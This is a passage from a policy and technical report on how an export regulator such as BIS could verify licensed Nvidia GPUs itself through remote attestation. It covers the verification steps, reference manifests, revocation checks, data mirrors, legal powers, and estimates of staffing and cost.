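Finally, Intel retired versions 2 and 3 of the interface through which verifiers fetch its data. Version 4 had been available since 2021, according to Intel's *PCS V3 V4 migration guide*, but some users evidently needed longer to switch. Intel first planned to retire the old versions by 31 October 2025, then postponed the date to 30 April 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*) and again to 13 May 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*). A June 2026 copy of Intel's documentation describes only version 4.

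Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows version of its DCAP software by the end of 2026, but according to its release notes, this does not affect the Linux version.

None of these jobs is difficult for a competent engineer, but they came up within about 18 months, and Intel set deadlines for several of them. If an authority had commissioned a verifier and not maintained it, the verifier would soon have accepted old tables or been unable to fetch new ones.

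### Checking services that remain

Intel still checks evidence for some customers. In 2018, it said it did not intend to build a service with DCAP "at this time". In September 2023, it launched one called Intel Trust Authority, as IT Brew's *Intel rolls out security attestation feature for sensitive environments* (2023) reported. Intel sold it by subscription at first. Intel's *What's new* says that since June 2025 the service has been free for customers who use protected machines on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud, and that Intel does not currently support customers elsewhere.

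Intel runs the verifier in Trust Authority, unlike in the old service's successor, though the customer can write the appraisal policy. Intel says the service applies new tables as soon as they are published, so by default it uses newer reference values than a verifier that requests Intel's data without specifying a version. But a regulator that used the service would again have to trust Intel to apply the policy correctly.

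Outside certification doesn't remove that need. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025), valid until 4 September 2026, confirms that Trust Authority's security management met ISO 27001, an international standard. It covers how Intel protects the service, not whether each verdict is right.

A regulator with its own verifier could still use Intel's service as a cross-check, if Intel agreed to support this use. The regulator could submit the same evidence to both and investigate any disagreement. This could reveal a bug in either verifier or an outdated table in the regulator's copy of Intel's published data, but not an error in a table that both had used.

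AMD also publishes certificates for SEV-SNP, its feature for protecting whole virtual machines. Its Key Distribution Service supplies the certificate for a particular chip at a particular firmware level, along with the certificates above it in the chain and a revocation list. AMD does not appear to offer a public service that appraises the evidence, or a signed table of statuses like Intel's. The verifier's owner has to choose the minimum firmware versions, which would give a regulator more freedom than Intel's tables do but also more work.

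## Checking Nvidia chips from Nvidia's published data

Nvidia still runs its checking service, NRAS, but it also publishes enough data for others to check its recent data-centre GPUs themselves. Its RIM Service is a file server for reference integrity manifests, and another service answers queries about revoked certificates. Nvidia (2023) publishes the root and intermediate certificates for its devices. Nvidia's local verifier, which does the work of NRAS on the customer's own computer, uses all of this data. A regulator could run that program or write its own.

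### The check, step by step

To check a GPU in a Malaysian data centre, an export authority's verifier would take the ten steps below. Steps 3 to 8 follow Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists every check that Nvidia's own verifiers report.

1. Issue a nonce. The verifier generates 32 random bytes, records when it did so and for which chip, and sends them to the operator.
2. Receive the evidence and certificates. The operator's server passes the nonce to the GPU, which signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements. The operator sends back the report and the GPU's certificate chain.
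3. Validate the chain to a stored root. The verifier checks each certificate against the one above it, up to a root certificate that the regulator obtained from Nvidia beforehand. It ignores any root that arrives with the evidence, since a cheat could have made one. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.
4. Query revocation. The verifier asks Nvidia's revocation service about the certificates in the chain. The service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each, and the verifier checks the signature on the answer.
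5. Check the report's signature and nonce. The signature must match the key in the GPU's certificate, and the nonce must be the one from step 1.
6. Fetch the manifests. A GPU needs one for its driver and one for its VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the board. The verifier reads both version numbers from the signed report and requests the manifest for each.
7. Verify the manifests' signatures. The verifier repeats steps 3 and 4 for the certificates that signed the manifests. It also checks that each manifest is for the version it asked for.
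8. Compare the measurements. Every measurement has a numbered position. The verifier makes sure that the two manifests don't both give a value for the same position, then compares each reference value with the chip's.
9. Apply the policy. The regulator's own rules decide whether a chip with these results passes.
10. Record the result. The regulator saves the verdict with the nonce, evidence, certificates, revocation answers, manifests and policy, so that it can repeat the check years later.

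The verifier contacts Nvidia's servers in steps 4, 6 and 7, but only to collect signed data. The regulator's software makes every comparison and does not use NRAS.

The step at which a chip fails affects what the regulator should do next. A wrong nonce may mean the operator sent an old report or mixed up two chips, and a second request would settle it. A mismatch in step 8 may mean unapproved firmware, or something harmless like the memory repair that caused good Hopper chips to fail.

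### Comparing a manifest by hand

The IETF working group on remote attestation provided a public example of steps 6 to 8 in April 2025, when it examined the RIM Service and downloaded the manifest for one firmware version of the ConnectX-7. The ConnectX-7 is a network card, not an AI chip, but Nvidia distributes the card's reference values through the same service as those for GPUs.

The manifest contains five reference values. The value in position 1 is a short version number, and the other four are SHA-512 hashes, each 128 hexadecimal characters long. The table shows the first eight characters of each value beside the reports from two imaginary cards.

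| Position | Nvidia's reference value | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 | 00000001 | 00000001 |
| 2 | f8f6ea6f | f8f6ea6f | f8f6ea6f |
| 3 | 0598af8e | 0598af8e | 0598af8e |
| 4 | 52cf172e | 52cf172e | 9b03d1c8 |
| 5 | 6ac2edc7 | 6ac2edc7 | 6ac2edc7 |

Card A matches if the remaining characters also agree. Card B doesn't match because its value at position 4 differs, and the size of that difference doesn't show how much the firmware changed. The manifest doesn't label its positions, so an investigator would have to look up position 4 in Nvidia's separate description of the card's measurements.

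The verifier has to check who signed the values before relying on them. The manifest includes the signing certificate's web address and fingerprint. The certificate is valid from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2039. It is the last in a chain of three that starts with a root certificate for manifests, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The regulator should store that root too, because a forger could write a manifest that points to the forger's own certificate.

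If the signing key leaked in 2030, the certificate would not expire for at least nine more years. Until then, only a revocation check would protect the regulator.

### How GPU manifests differ

The ConnectX-7 manifest is a CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a compact binary format that the IETF is still drafting. When the working group looked, the ConnectX-7 was the only product on the service that used it. Nvidia now also uses it for the ConnectX-8, the ConnectX-9 and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia's GPU manifests use SWID (software identification), an older text format based on XML.

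The comparison in step 8 works the same way in both formats, but a GPU check involves more data:

| | ConnectX-7 | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests | One | Two, for the driver and the VBIOS |
| Format | CoRIM | SWID |
| Values to compare | Five | Up to 64 |
| Signing certificates expire | 2039 | 2027 in one sample |

In Intel's (2026) sample verdict on two Blackwell GPUs, the certificates behind the VBIOS manifest expire in October 2027 and those behind the driver manifest in December. Unless Nvidia re-signs the manifests by then, verifiers that enforce expiry will reject them, the same problem Intel's customers faced in May 2025. The chips' own certificates don't expire until the year 9999, so a regulator has to rely on revocation to invalidate them.

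### What the IETF study criticised

The IETF group criticized how Nvidia packages the data but found no fault in the cryptography. A regulator would need some programming time to deal with most of the problems, but one could cause wrong verdicts.

Nvidia's manifest for the ConnectX-7 gives the product name only in the identifier of the whole file. The section that contains the reference values names only the vendor, Nvidia, and has its own identifier, which consists of a device number and the firmware version. The IETF format is designed so that each statement of reference values describes itself. If a regulator loaded the values from hundreds of manifests into one database, it could not pick out those for the ConnectX-7 unless it had added its own labels. A programmer who got the labels wrong could compare a card with another product's values.

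The study also found that the signing certificate's address was so deep in the file that the certificate might be less useful. Signers usually attach the whole certificate chain to the signature, which would also save the verifier a download.

The ConnectX-7's documentation did not explain the version number in position 1. The group inferred a likely meaning from the BlueField-3's documentation. A regulator defending a failed check before a tribunal would want firmer evidence of what the number means.

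The file's wrapper used an older draft of the CoRIM standard, so the group had to edit the file before a standard tool could read it. In another part of the same guide, Nvidia later told users to install a compatibility version of the tool. The RIM Service also provided no instructions on how long a client could keep a copy of a manifest, so each verifier has to guess when to check for a new one.

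The GPU documentation also has gaps. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the RIM Service, the name of a VBIOS manifest consists of a board number, a product code and a board identifier, but a name on the list that the IETF group downloaded has a fourth part, which looks like the firmware version. According to Nvidia's list of checks, a GPU must be an Ampere or Hopper chip to pass the design check, but the Blackwell chips in Intel's sample pass it. A competent programmer could work around both gaps, but only by testing against the live service.

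### Old firmware can match

A match in step 8 shows that the chip runs firmware that Nvidia released, but not that the firmware is recent or safe. The verifier fetches the manifest for whatever version the chip reports, so a chip with old firmware still matches the reference values for that version.

In April 2025, the RIM Service listed a manifest for version 535.104.05 of the Hopper driver. As long as that manifest and its certificates remain valid, a chip running that driver will match, even if Nvidia has fixed a serious flaw in later versions. The GPUs in Intel's sample run a later version, 590.48.01.

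Intel's tables give each firmware level a status, such as "out of date". Nvidia's documented checks include nothing similar. Nvidia can revoke the certificate used to sign a manifest, which its *Architecture Overview* describes as the protection against compromised manifests. But revocation is a drastic remedy for an ordinary security flaw, because any other manifest signed with the same certificate would fail too.

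The regulator therefore has to set its own minimum versions in step 9, which means following Nvidia's security announcements and judging which flaws matter. If it sets no minimum, its verifier may pass a chip whose firmware has a publicly known security flaw.

### What Nvidia's tool already allows

A regulator could base its verifier on Nvidia's open-source attestation software. Nvidia released version 1.0.0 of the current edition in January 2026, according to its download archive. The software includes the command-line tool nvattest, which checks evidence locally unless the user chooses the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

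The tool can collect evidence on one computer and check it on another. An operator in Malaysia could run the collection command with the regulator's nonce and send the output file to the regulator in Washington. The regulator would run the checking command on it with the same nonce, and its computer would not need a GPU. Nvidia's *User Guide* includes sample code for the whole sequence, from generating a 32-byte nonce to printing the verdict.

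Users can also change the addresses from which Nvidia's tool fetches manifests and revocation status, so a regulator could use its own servers. Programmers who build on the underlying software can load manifests from a local folder, as Nvidia's *Configuration Guide* shows, or replace the component that requests revocation status, an option listed in Nvidia's *group attest*.

The policy is a separate file in Rego, a language for writing such rules. Nvidia's sample policy requires secure boot to be on, so that the chip runs only approved start-up code, and the debugging functions to be off. An export authority might extend it like this:

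- secure boot is on and debugging is off
- the driver and VBIOS versions are on the authority's approved list
- the chip's unique identifier is on the list of chips licensed to this operator.

With the current format for results, a regulator can't write a policy rule that accepts a mismatch in one position because of a known repair and rejects every other mismatch. Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* explains that the policy receives a list of results for each device, not the measurements themselves. The list shows the whole comparison in step 8 as a single success or failure. An older format for NRAS results listed the mismatched positions, with both values. To get that detail from its own verifier, the regulator would probably have to modify the source code, which the licence permits.

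Nvidia says the current software can also attest GPUs outside confidential computing mode. A regulator would need this because it has to check chips whether or not their owners use that mode.

Nvidia nevertheless recommends NRAS, and its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* says that this cloud route is the most secure and the simplest to operate. This makes sense for a customer who would otherwise run the verifier on a machine that an attacker might control. A regulator would run the verifier on its own computer, away from the operator, so NRAS would add little security.

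### The remaining ties to Nvidia

By default, the local verifier still contacts Nvidia during a check. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the RIM Service and the revocation service among its components. If either service is unavailable and the regulator has no copy of its data, the check can't finish.

Nvidia also controls access to both services. In April 2025, the IETF group could download a manifest with a one-line command and no account. Nvidia then announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025, and that it would limit how often users could make requests without one. Users get keys through an Nvidia account, so the company could in principle refuse or cancel a regulator's key.

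Under Nvidia's (2025) terms for the free tier, customers may use the services for testing, development and research but not in production. They may not use the output to develop competing products, and Nvidia doesn't guarantee that the services will be available. Routine checks of licensed chips would almost certainly count as production, so a regulator would need a commercial licence, a special agreement or a law requiring Nvidia to supply the data.

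Queries also give Nvidia information about the regulator's work. Nvidia's privacy notice says the company collects users' IP addresses, along with each GPU's unique identity and certificates, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them to provide the service or for security and troubleshooting. A request for a manifest reveals only a product and version, which thousands of chips may share. A revocation query reveals more because it can concern a single chip's certificate. If a regulator suddenly asked about 500 chips that Nvidia had sold to one company, Nvidia could guess that the company was under investigation.

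Finally, a regulator still depends on Nvidia because only Nvidia knows exactly what a GPU's measurements mean. Nvidia's documentation divides them into six categories, including hardware settings, firmware, runtime states and "signed opaque data", which Nvidia describes as proprietary. A regulator can tell that the measurement at position 30 doesn't match its reference value, but it may have to ask Nvidia what that measurement represents.

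Even the category names can be misleading. In the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified version of Nvidia's driver. The reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it. For the part of the driver that runs on the server's main processor, the reply said Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

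A regulator could easily misread "driver verified" in a report, because the operator may still have altered the driver on the server. The regulator would have to detect this another way, such as by attesting the server's CPU and the software it started.

### What a mirror would change

A regulator could remove some of these dependencies by keeping a mirror, its own copy of Nvidia's published data. Nvidia signs each manifest, so a copy on the regulator's server is as trustworthy as the original, whoever delivered it.

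The RIM Service provides a list of all its manifests. The regulator's software could fetch that list every night, download any new manifests, verify their signatures and store them with the date. Its verifier would then read manifests only from these stored copies. Nvidia would see only the nightly downloads, which would not reveal which firmware the regulator had found on which chips.

The mirror would also keep the original file if Nvidia withdrew a manifest or replaced it under the same name, so the regulator could ask Nvidia why.

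Revocation data is harder to copy because it goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the revocation service shows a sample response from 11 September 2024, with the next update due 24 hours later. If that interval still applies, the mirror needs a new response for each certificate every day, and the regulator could learn of a revocation up to a day late.

A stored answer also can't include a fresh nonce, since only Nvidia's service can sign one. The regulator would have to turn off the nonce check for revocation answers (a setting described in Nvidia's *Evidence Policy*) and rely on the dates instead. The regulator should still use a fresh nonce for the GPU's report in step 1.

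An authority with 100,000 licensed chips would need 100,000 queries about individual chips for each daily update, or slightly more than one per second if spread over the day, plus a few for the certificates the chips share. This is a modest load for a computer, but it may exceed Nvidia's limit for users without a key. Asking about every chip every day would hide which ones the authority was investigating, though Nvidia would still learn which chips were on the list.

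The operator could instead fetch the revocation answer for its own chip and send it with the evidence. The regulator would check Nvidia's signature and the date. Nvidia would then see a query only from the operator. If that query included a nonce chosen by the regulator, the regulator would also know that the answer was fresh. Nvidia's standard tools would probably need some modification, because they are designed to make the query themselves.

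The table shows how far a mirror would help with each tie:

| Tie to Nvidia | With the regulator's own mirror |
|---|---|
| Live requests for manifests | Gone |
| Live requests about revocation | Reduced to a daily update |
| Nvidia sees which firmware the regulator looks up | Gone, if the mirror downloads everything |
| Nvidia sees which chips the regulator looks up | Reduced to the full list of chips |
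| Access keys and terms of use | Unchanged |
| Meaning of the measurements | Unchanged |

If Nvidia's services failed for a few hours, a regulator with a mirror could carry on as normal. If Nvidia cut off access for a month, the verifier could still check signatures and compare measurements for known firmware, but its revocation answers would be weeks old and it would have no manifests for new releases. The regulator should set a policy in advance for how long it will accept old answers.

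Nvidia sells a similar product, Trust Outpost, which runs on the customer's premises and stores copies of manifests and revocation data. Nvidia recommends it for networks without an internet connection and for organisations with strict rules about where data may go. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says access requires an agreement with the company. Subscribers can download the program, its installation files and a bundle of source code, according to Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*.

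Trust Outpost might save a regulator months of engineering. But it would also make the regulator a subscriber of the company whose chips it was checking, and Trust Outpost's copies of the data would still need updates from Nvidia. A regulator that wanted to depend less on Nvidia would do better to build its own mirror, if it could get the right to copy the data.

### Verifiers that send GPU evidence back to Nvidia

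A regulator might also consider a verifier from another company or an open-source project. For Nvidia GPUs, several of these forward the evidence to NRAS and return its result, so a regulator using one would still be relying on Nvidia to judge the evidence.

Intel Trust Authority, the checking service that Intel still runs, relies by default on Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) to check Nvidia GPUs. In June 2026, Intel described a combined server check in which its service verifies the Intel processor's evidence and sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS. Intel's service then includes Nvidia's signed verdict in its own. If NRAS is unavailable, the customer gets an error and no verdict.

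Intel now offers an optional local verifier for the GPU part, which makes the comparison without calling NRAS for a verdict. It still gets the manifests and revocation status from Nvidia. With this option, Intel's service does the check instead of Nvidia's servers, so the regulator would still not be doing it itself.

Trustee is an open-source verifier from the Confidential Containers project, which protects packaged programs in the cloud. It can release a secret, such as a decryption key, after a machine passes its check. Anyone can run Trustee on their own computers, and it has its own store of reference values, as Nvidia's *Attestation* describes. A regulator could therefore easily assume that its copy checks everything locally.

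Under the default settings that Nvidia described in April and May 2026, Trustee relies on the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) to evaluate evidence from GPUs. An earlier edition of Nvidia's guide also says that Trustee uses NRAS when installed by the standard instructions. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* likewise pairs the company's own edition of Trustee with NRAS for Nvidia GPUs. Red Hat's *Investigate the attestation options available for NVIDIA GPU on Bare Metal* mentions two approaches to GPU attestation in Trustee, so NRAS isn't the only possibility, but a regulator would have to select and test the alternative.

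Smaller tools can also depend on Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Confident Security, which runs AI models privately for its customers, wrote a replacement for some of Nvidia's software in another programming language. According to its announcement, *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust*, the library collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and has NRAS verify it.

To find out whether a product sends GPU evidence to NRAS, a regulator can block the product's connection to NRAS, leave the manifest and revocation services reachable, and submit evidence from a chip known to be sound. If no GPU verdict comes back, the product depends on NRAS. The regulator may also be able to tell from the contents of a verdict. In Intel's sample, the issuer field of each GPU result contains the web address of NRAS.

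## What an export authority would need to run its own verifier

An export authority could run its own verifier on one ordinary server. To use the results, it would also need a list of the chips that should be reporting, staff to investigate failures, and legal powers over companies that may not want to cooperate. BIS is a good worked example because it already licenses AI chips, inspects some exports abroad, and publishes figures on its staff and budget.

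### Seven jobs around the software

BIS would need a register of licensed chips, because it could not notice that a chip was missing without knowing that it existed. Each entry would give the chip's unique identifier, licence, owner, approved site and last valid reply. The register would need constant correction. When a technician in Malaysia replaces a broken GPU, for example, the new one has a different identifier. Until the operator reports the swap, BIS would see a licensed chip stop replying and an unknown one appear.

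A register would also save time in investigations. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened a case on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. It sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and checked the site the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. With a register, investigators would have started with a list of the chips.

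Chips already smuggled would stay off the register because their owners have no reason to enrol them. Epoch, an AI research non-profit, estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

BIS would then need a service that sends each operator a nonce, records which chip the nonce was for, and receives the evidence. This service has to be reliable, because if it goes down for a day, every chip misses its deadline, and BIS can't tell a smuggled chip from one whose operator tried to answer.

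Engineers would also maintain the mirror of the chipmaker's published data, mostly by watching for new manifests, certificates about to expire and changes to the chipmaker's interfaces. Intel's customers faced several such deadlines within about 18 months.

Policy staff would decide which firmware versions pass, which known repairs to tolerate, and how long an operator has to install an update. They would need enough technical knowledge to read a security advisory and judge whether a flaw would let an owner forge evidence.

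Analysts would handle failures by asking the operator for an explanation, requesting a second report, and either closing the case or referring it to an investigator. The three ratings BIS already uses for its physical checks would suit this work too. A check is "favorable" if the owner is following the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete it. "Unverified" would be the right rating for a chip that doesn't reply.

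The system would need its own security team. A database that shows where a million AI chips are and which ones run vulnerable firmware would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. An intruder who could edit the policy or the register could also make a missing chip look legitimate.

Finally, BIS would need inspectors for cases that analysts couldn't settle from their desks.

### Legal powers

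BIS would need the power to receive the chips' raw evidence from operators. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, it already expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how foreign data centres vet their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Daily evidence would be a larger demand, because operators would have to send it even when nobody suspected them of anything.

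A licence condition is the most direct way to secure the chip owner's cooperation. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that BIS could make verification a condition of export. The condition could require the owner to answer every nonce within a set time and to bind any later buyer to do the same. BIS would need a new rule or a law to cover chips that left the United States before it introduced the condition, or chips that need no licence. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would let the Commerce Department demand information about a chip's location and end user, but it is less clear that this would include evidence about firmware.

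BIS would also need the power to make chipmakers publish their data on time. "On time" would need a precise definition, since Intel publishes its strictest tables promptly but, by default, gives verifiers tables that can be a year behind. A workable duty might require the chipmaker to:

- publish each manifest no later than the firmware or driver it describes
- report revoked certificates within a day
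- replace signing certificates at least three months before they expire
- explain what each measurement represents
- let the regulator copy the data and keep it indefinitely
- tell the regulator in confidence about any flaw that lets an owner forge evidence.

Nvidia needs export licences, so BIS could probably make some of these duties conditions of those licences. A law would be more secure because a later administration could not drop the duties so easily.

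### How much work the checks would create

The verifier would need little computing power. Checking one million chips once a day requires 11.6 appraisals per second. Assuming, cautiously, that each appraisal takes a tenth of a second of processor time for a few signatures and at most 64 comparisons, the load would occupy little more than one processor core. If every operator replied in the same hour, the rate would rise to 278 per second and the load to about 28 cores, which a single large server could handle. BIS could avoid the peak by sending its nonces at different times of day.

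Staff are the larger expense. The authority needs Nf/(dc) analysts at work each day, where N is the number of chips, d is the number of days between checks of each chip, f is the share of checks that honest chips fail, and c is the number of cases an analyst can close in a day.

If BIS checked a million chips daily and 0.1% of the checks failed for innocent reasons, it would have 1,000 cases to close each day. It would need 50 analysts if each closed 20 cases a day. With 100,000 chips, it would have 100 cases a day and need 5 analysts.

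Chips report every day of the year. If an analyst works 220 days a year, BIS would have to employ 83 analysts to have the equivalent of 50 at work every day. For the smaller fleet, it would have to employ 9.

The table shows how many analysts would have to be at work each day for a million chips, still assuming 20 cases each:

| Innocent failures per check | Checked daily | Checked weekly | Checked every 30 days |
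|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 500 | 71 | 17 |

The 0.1% is a guess, because Nvidia and the large cloud companies do not appear to have published how often sound GPUs fail attestation. A regulator would want to measure this in a trial before hiring anyone. Twenty cases a day per analyst is optimistic, since it allows only 24 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. If an analyst has to write to a data centre in another time zone and read the reply, two hours might be more realistic. The daily check at 0.1% would then need 250 analysts at work instead of 50.

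Some of this work is easy to automate. If a network fault caused the failure, the software can send a new nonce and try again. If four out of five failures disappear on the second attempt (another assumption), 1,000 cases become 200.

The table also assumes that each check's result is independent of earlier ones. That is reasonable for network faults, but a chip with outdated firmware fails every check until the operator updates it. Suppose one operator has 1,000 chips on a version that BIS no longer accepts. Checking weekly instead of daily would hardly reduce the work, because the same chips would still fail. Grouping the failures would help much more, because an analyst could handle all 1,000 with one message to the operator.

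Missing replies could easily outnumber failed checks. If 1% of chips are switched off for repairs on a given day, BIS would get no reply from 10,000 of the million chips it checks. BIS could let operators declare repairs in advance, and it could open a case only when a chip has not replied for three days. But three days is long enough to fly a server out of the country, so BIS might allow less time at sites where it suspects smuggling.

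### What BIS has now

BIS is a small agency with a growing budget. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. The administration wants a much larger increase for fiscal year 2027. The table combines figures from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* with the testimony of the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*:

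| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq gives a lower figure for enforcement, about $255 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million in total, most of what the bureau asked for.

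The request includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts. Kessler told Congress that they would do technical assessments and licensing determinations to support enforcement. BIS also wants 57 more enforcement analysts, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. A verifier would need roughly these kinds of people, but BIS is requesting them for other work.

The 38 technical posts are priced at about $308,000 each, which gives a rough basis for estimating the cost of a verification unit. Apart from the analysts, the staff numbers below are guesses. The security team has two people on duty at all hours, which takes ten employees.

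| Job | Staff for 100,000 chips | Staff for 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 4 | 8 |
| Evidence service, verifier and mirror | 10 | 12 |
| Policy | 5 | 5 |
| Security | 10 | 10 |
| Analysts, with daily checks and 0.1% failures | 9 | 83 |
| Total | 38 | 118 |
| Yearly cost at $308,000 per post | $12 million | $36 million |

The smaller unit would cost about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget, and the larger one about 15%, or 8% of the 2027 request. BIS could afford either if it received most of the requested increase, but it would have to hire the staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and she asked BIS how many of its own people had left since January 2025.

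Following up on failures may be harder for BIS than detecting them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 physical checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. BIS had left 99 of them open, and in 23 of those cases nobody had done the check. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

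A verifier for a million chips could produce more cases in one day than the 642 checks in that audit. The audit also found that BIS's case-tracking system can't send reminders about overdue checks, so officials have to look through them one at a time. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and plans to overhaul its computer systems. It would need to finish that work before connecting a verifier, or the failures would add to the backlog.

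Staff also need managers who let them pursue what they find. Unnamed former officials told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that received Nvidia chips, and that directors did nothing about it. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, one source said that senior officials had cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation that Lutnick interfered in cases "completely false". BIS also points to a rise in penalties, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

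If the allegations are right, the officers already had evidence, so a verifier would not have fixed the problem. But it would have left a dated record of each failed check, which is harder to ignore than an officer's suspicion.

### Inspections and location servers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks on exports of all kinds in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. If there were 25 officers throughout the year, they averaged about 65 checks each.

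Avellar describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive and costly, and recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. BIS doesn't publish the cost of a visit. Its 2027 budget request includes $151.9 million for 290 new agents and about 40 more officers abroad, or roughly $460,000 per person. At 65 visits per person a year, that is about $7,000 per visit. The figure for an officer abroad could be quite different, since most of the money is for agents.

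If a million chips were spread across 500 data centres with 2,000 chips each, visiting every site four times a year would take 2,000 visits, slightly more than the number of checks BIS now does for all exports. The visits would need 31 officers and cost about $14 million.

Visiting each site four times a year would cost about $14 million, less than half the cost of daily attestation for the same chips. Weekly attestation would need only about 12 analysts instead of 83, so it would also cost about $14 million. For the same money, BIS could have either four visits to each site or 52 signed reports from each chip every year. Visits would be better at exposing a decoy server or a false address, while reports would be better at showing that particular chips had changed or stopped reporting between visits.

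Remote verification and on-site inspection also work well together. An inspector with a list of 40 chips that stopped replying last week can go straight to those servers instead of trying to count 2,000 GPUs.

Servers for timed location checks would add little to the cost. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that at most several dozen servers worldwide would be enough to show that chips are not in restricted countries. It estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and calls these figures "extremely tentative". At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, not counting staff.

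Timed checks would give analysts more cases to review, because a reply can be slow even when the chip hasn't moved. On average, a message takes about 356 milliseconds to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back, according to IAPS. The round trip from Seoul to Bratislava takes about 349 milliseconds, although Bratislava is about nine times farther away. A slow reply therefore means only that BIS can't rule out that the chip has moved. Placing servers close to the approved sites would reduce these cases.

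### Government software that already does something similar

The US government has already written a verifier for ordinary computers. The National Security Agency (NSA) publishes HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up), an open-source tool that a buyer can use to check a newly delivered laptop or server.

The computer contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key and a certificate for that key from the TPM's maker. The computer's manufacturer can also supply a platform certificate, a signed list of the parts it installed. HIRS checks the signatures on both certificates and compares the list with the parts the computer reports. It can also compare firmware measurements with the manufacturer's reference values. The buyer decides which of these checks a machine must pass. As in a regulator-run check of AI chips, the manufacturer publishes signed data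 and someone else judges the machine.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included HIRS in a laboratory demonstration with Dell, HP and other computer makers, and described the results in a 2022 guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34). The project covered the creation of the manufacturer's records, the buyer's check on delivery and later checks while the machine was in use. It showed that a buyer could combine open-source and commercial tools to check laptops and servers from different makers against those makers' own records.

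Neither project is evidence that a government can run such a system at scale. The NSA describes HIRS as a proof of concept for testing and development, not for production, and NIST's guide is voluntary. The demonstration also involved a buyer who wanted to find any problems with its own computers, whereas the owner of a smuggled GPU wants to hide that something is wrong.

HIRS works with TPMs, so BIS would need new code to read a GPU's evidence. It could still borrow HIRS's design and perhaps some of its code for handling certificates.

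### Would the regulator always be behind?

Nvidia will always know about its own firmware before BIS does, and one result is false alarms. Suppose Nvidia releases a driver on Monday and the owners of 5% of a million chips install it that day. If BIS doesn't have the manifest yet, 50,000 sound chips will fail verification on Tuesday, which is 50 times the normal caseload.

BIS could prevent most of this if Nvidia had to publish the manifest before the driver and the mirror checked for new files every hour. BIS could also accept any driver with a valid manifest for the first 30 days while its staff decided whether to approve it. Staff would have to decide quickly. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, and users can't wait that long for a driver, especially one that fixes security flaws.

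The delay is more serious for flaws that the public doesn't know about. If Nvidia discovers in March that owners can forge the measurements of one firmware version and announces it in June, BIS would spend three months accepting reports from that version that could be forged. Requiring Nvidia to warn BIS in confidence would shorten this period, though Nvidia might reasonably worry about leaks, and it couldn't warn BIS about flaws that only attackers had found.

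If BIS had kept the evidence, it could at least search the spring's reports in June for chips on the vulnerable version.

A late manifest need not stop BIS from noticing that 200 chips have stopped reporting, because a new driver doesn't change which chips BIS has licensed. BIS could record the identity check and the firmware check separately, so that it doesn't mistake an unfamiliar driver for a missing chip.

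### Contracting out the work

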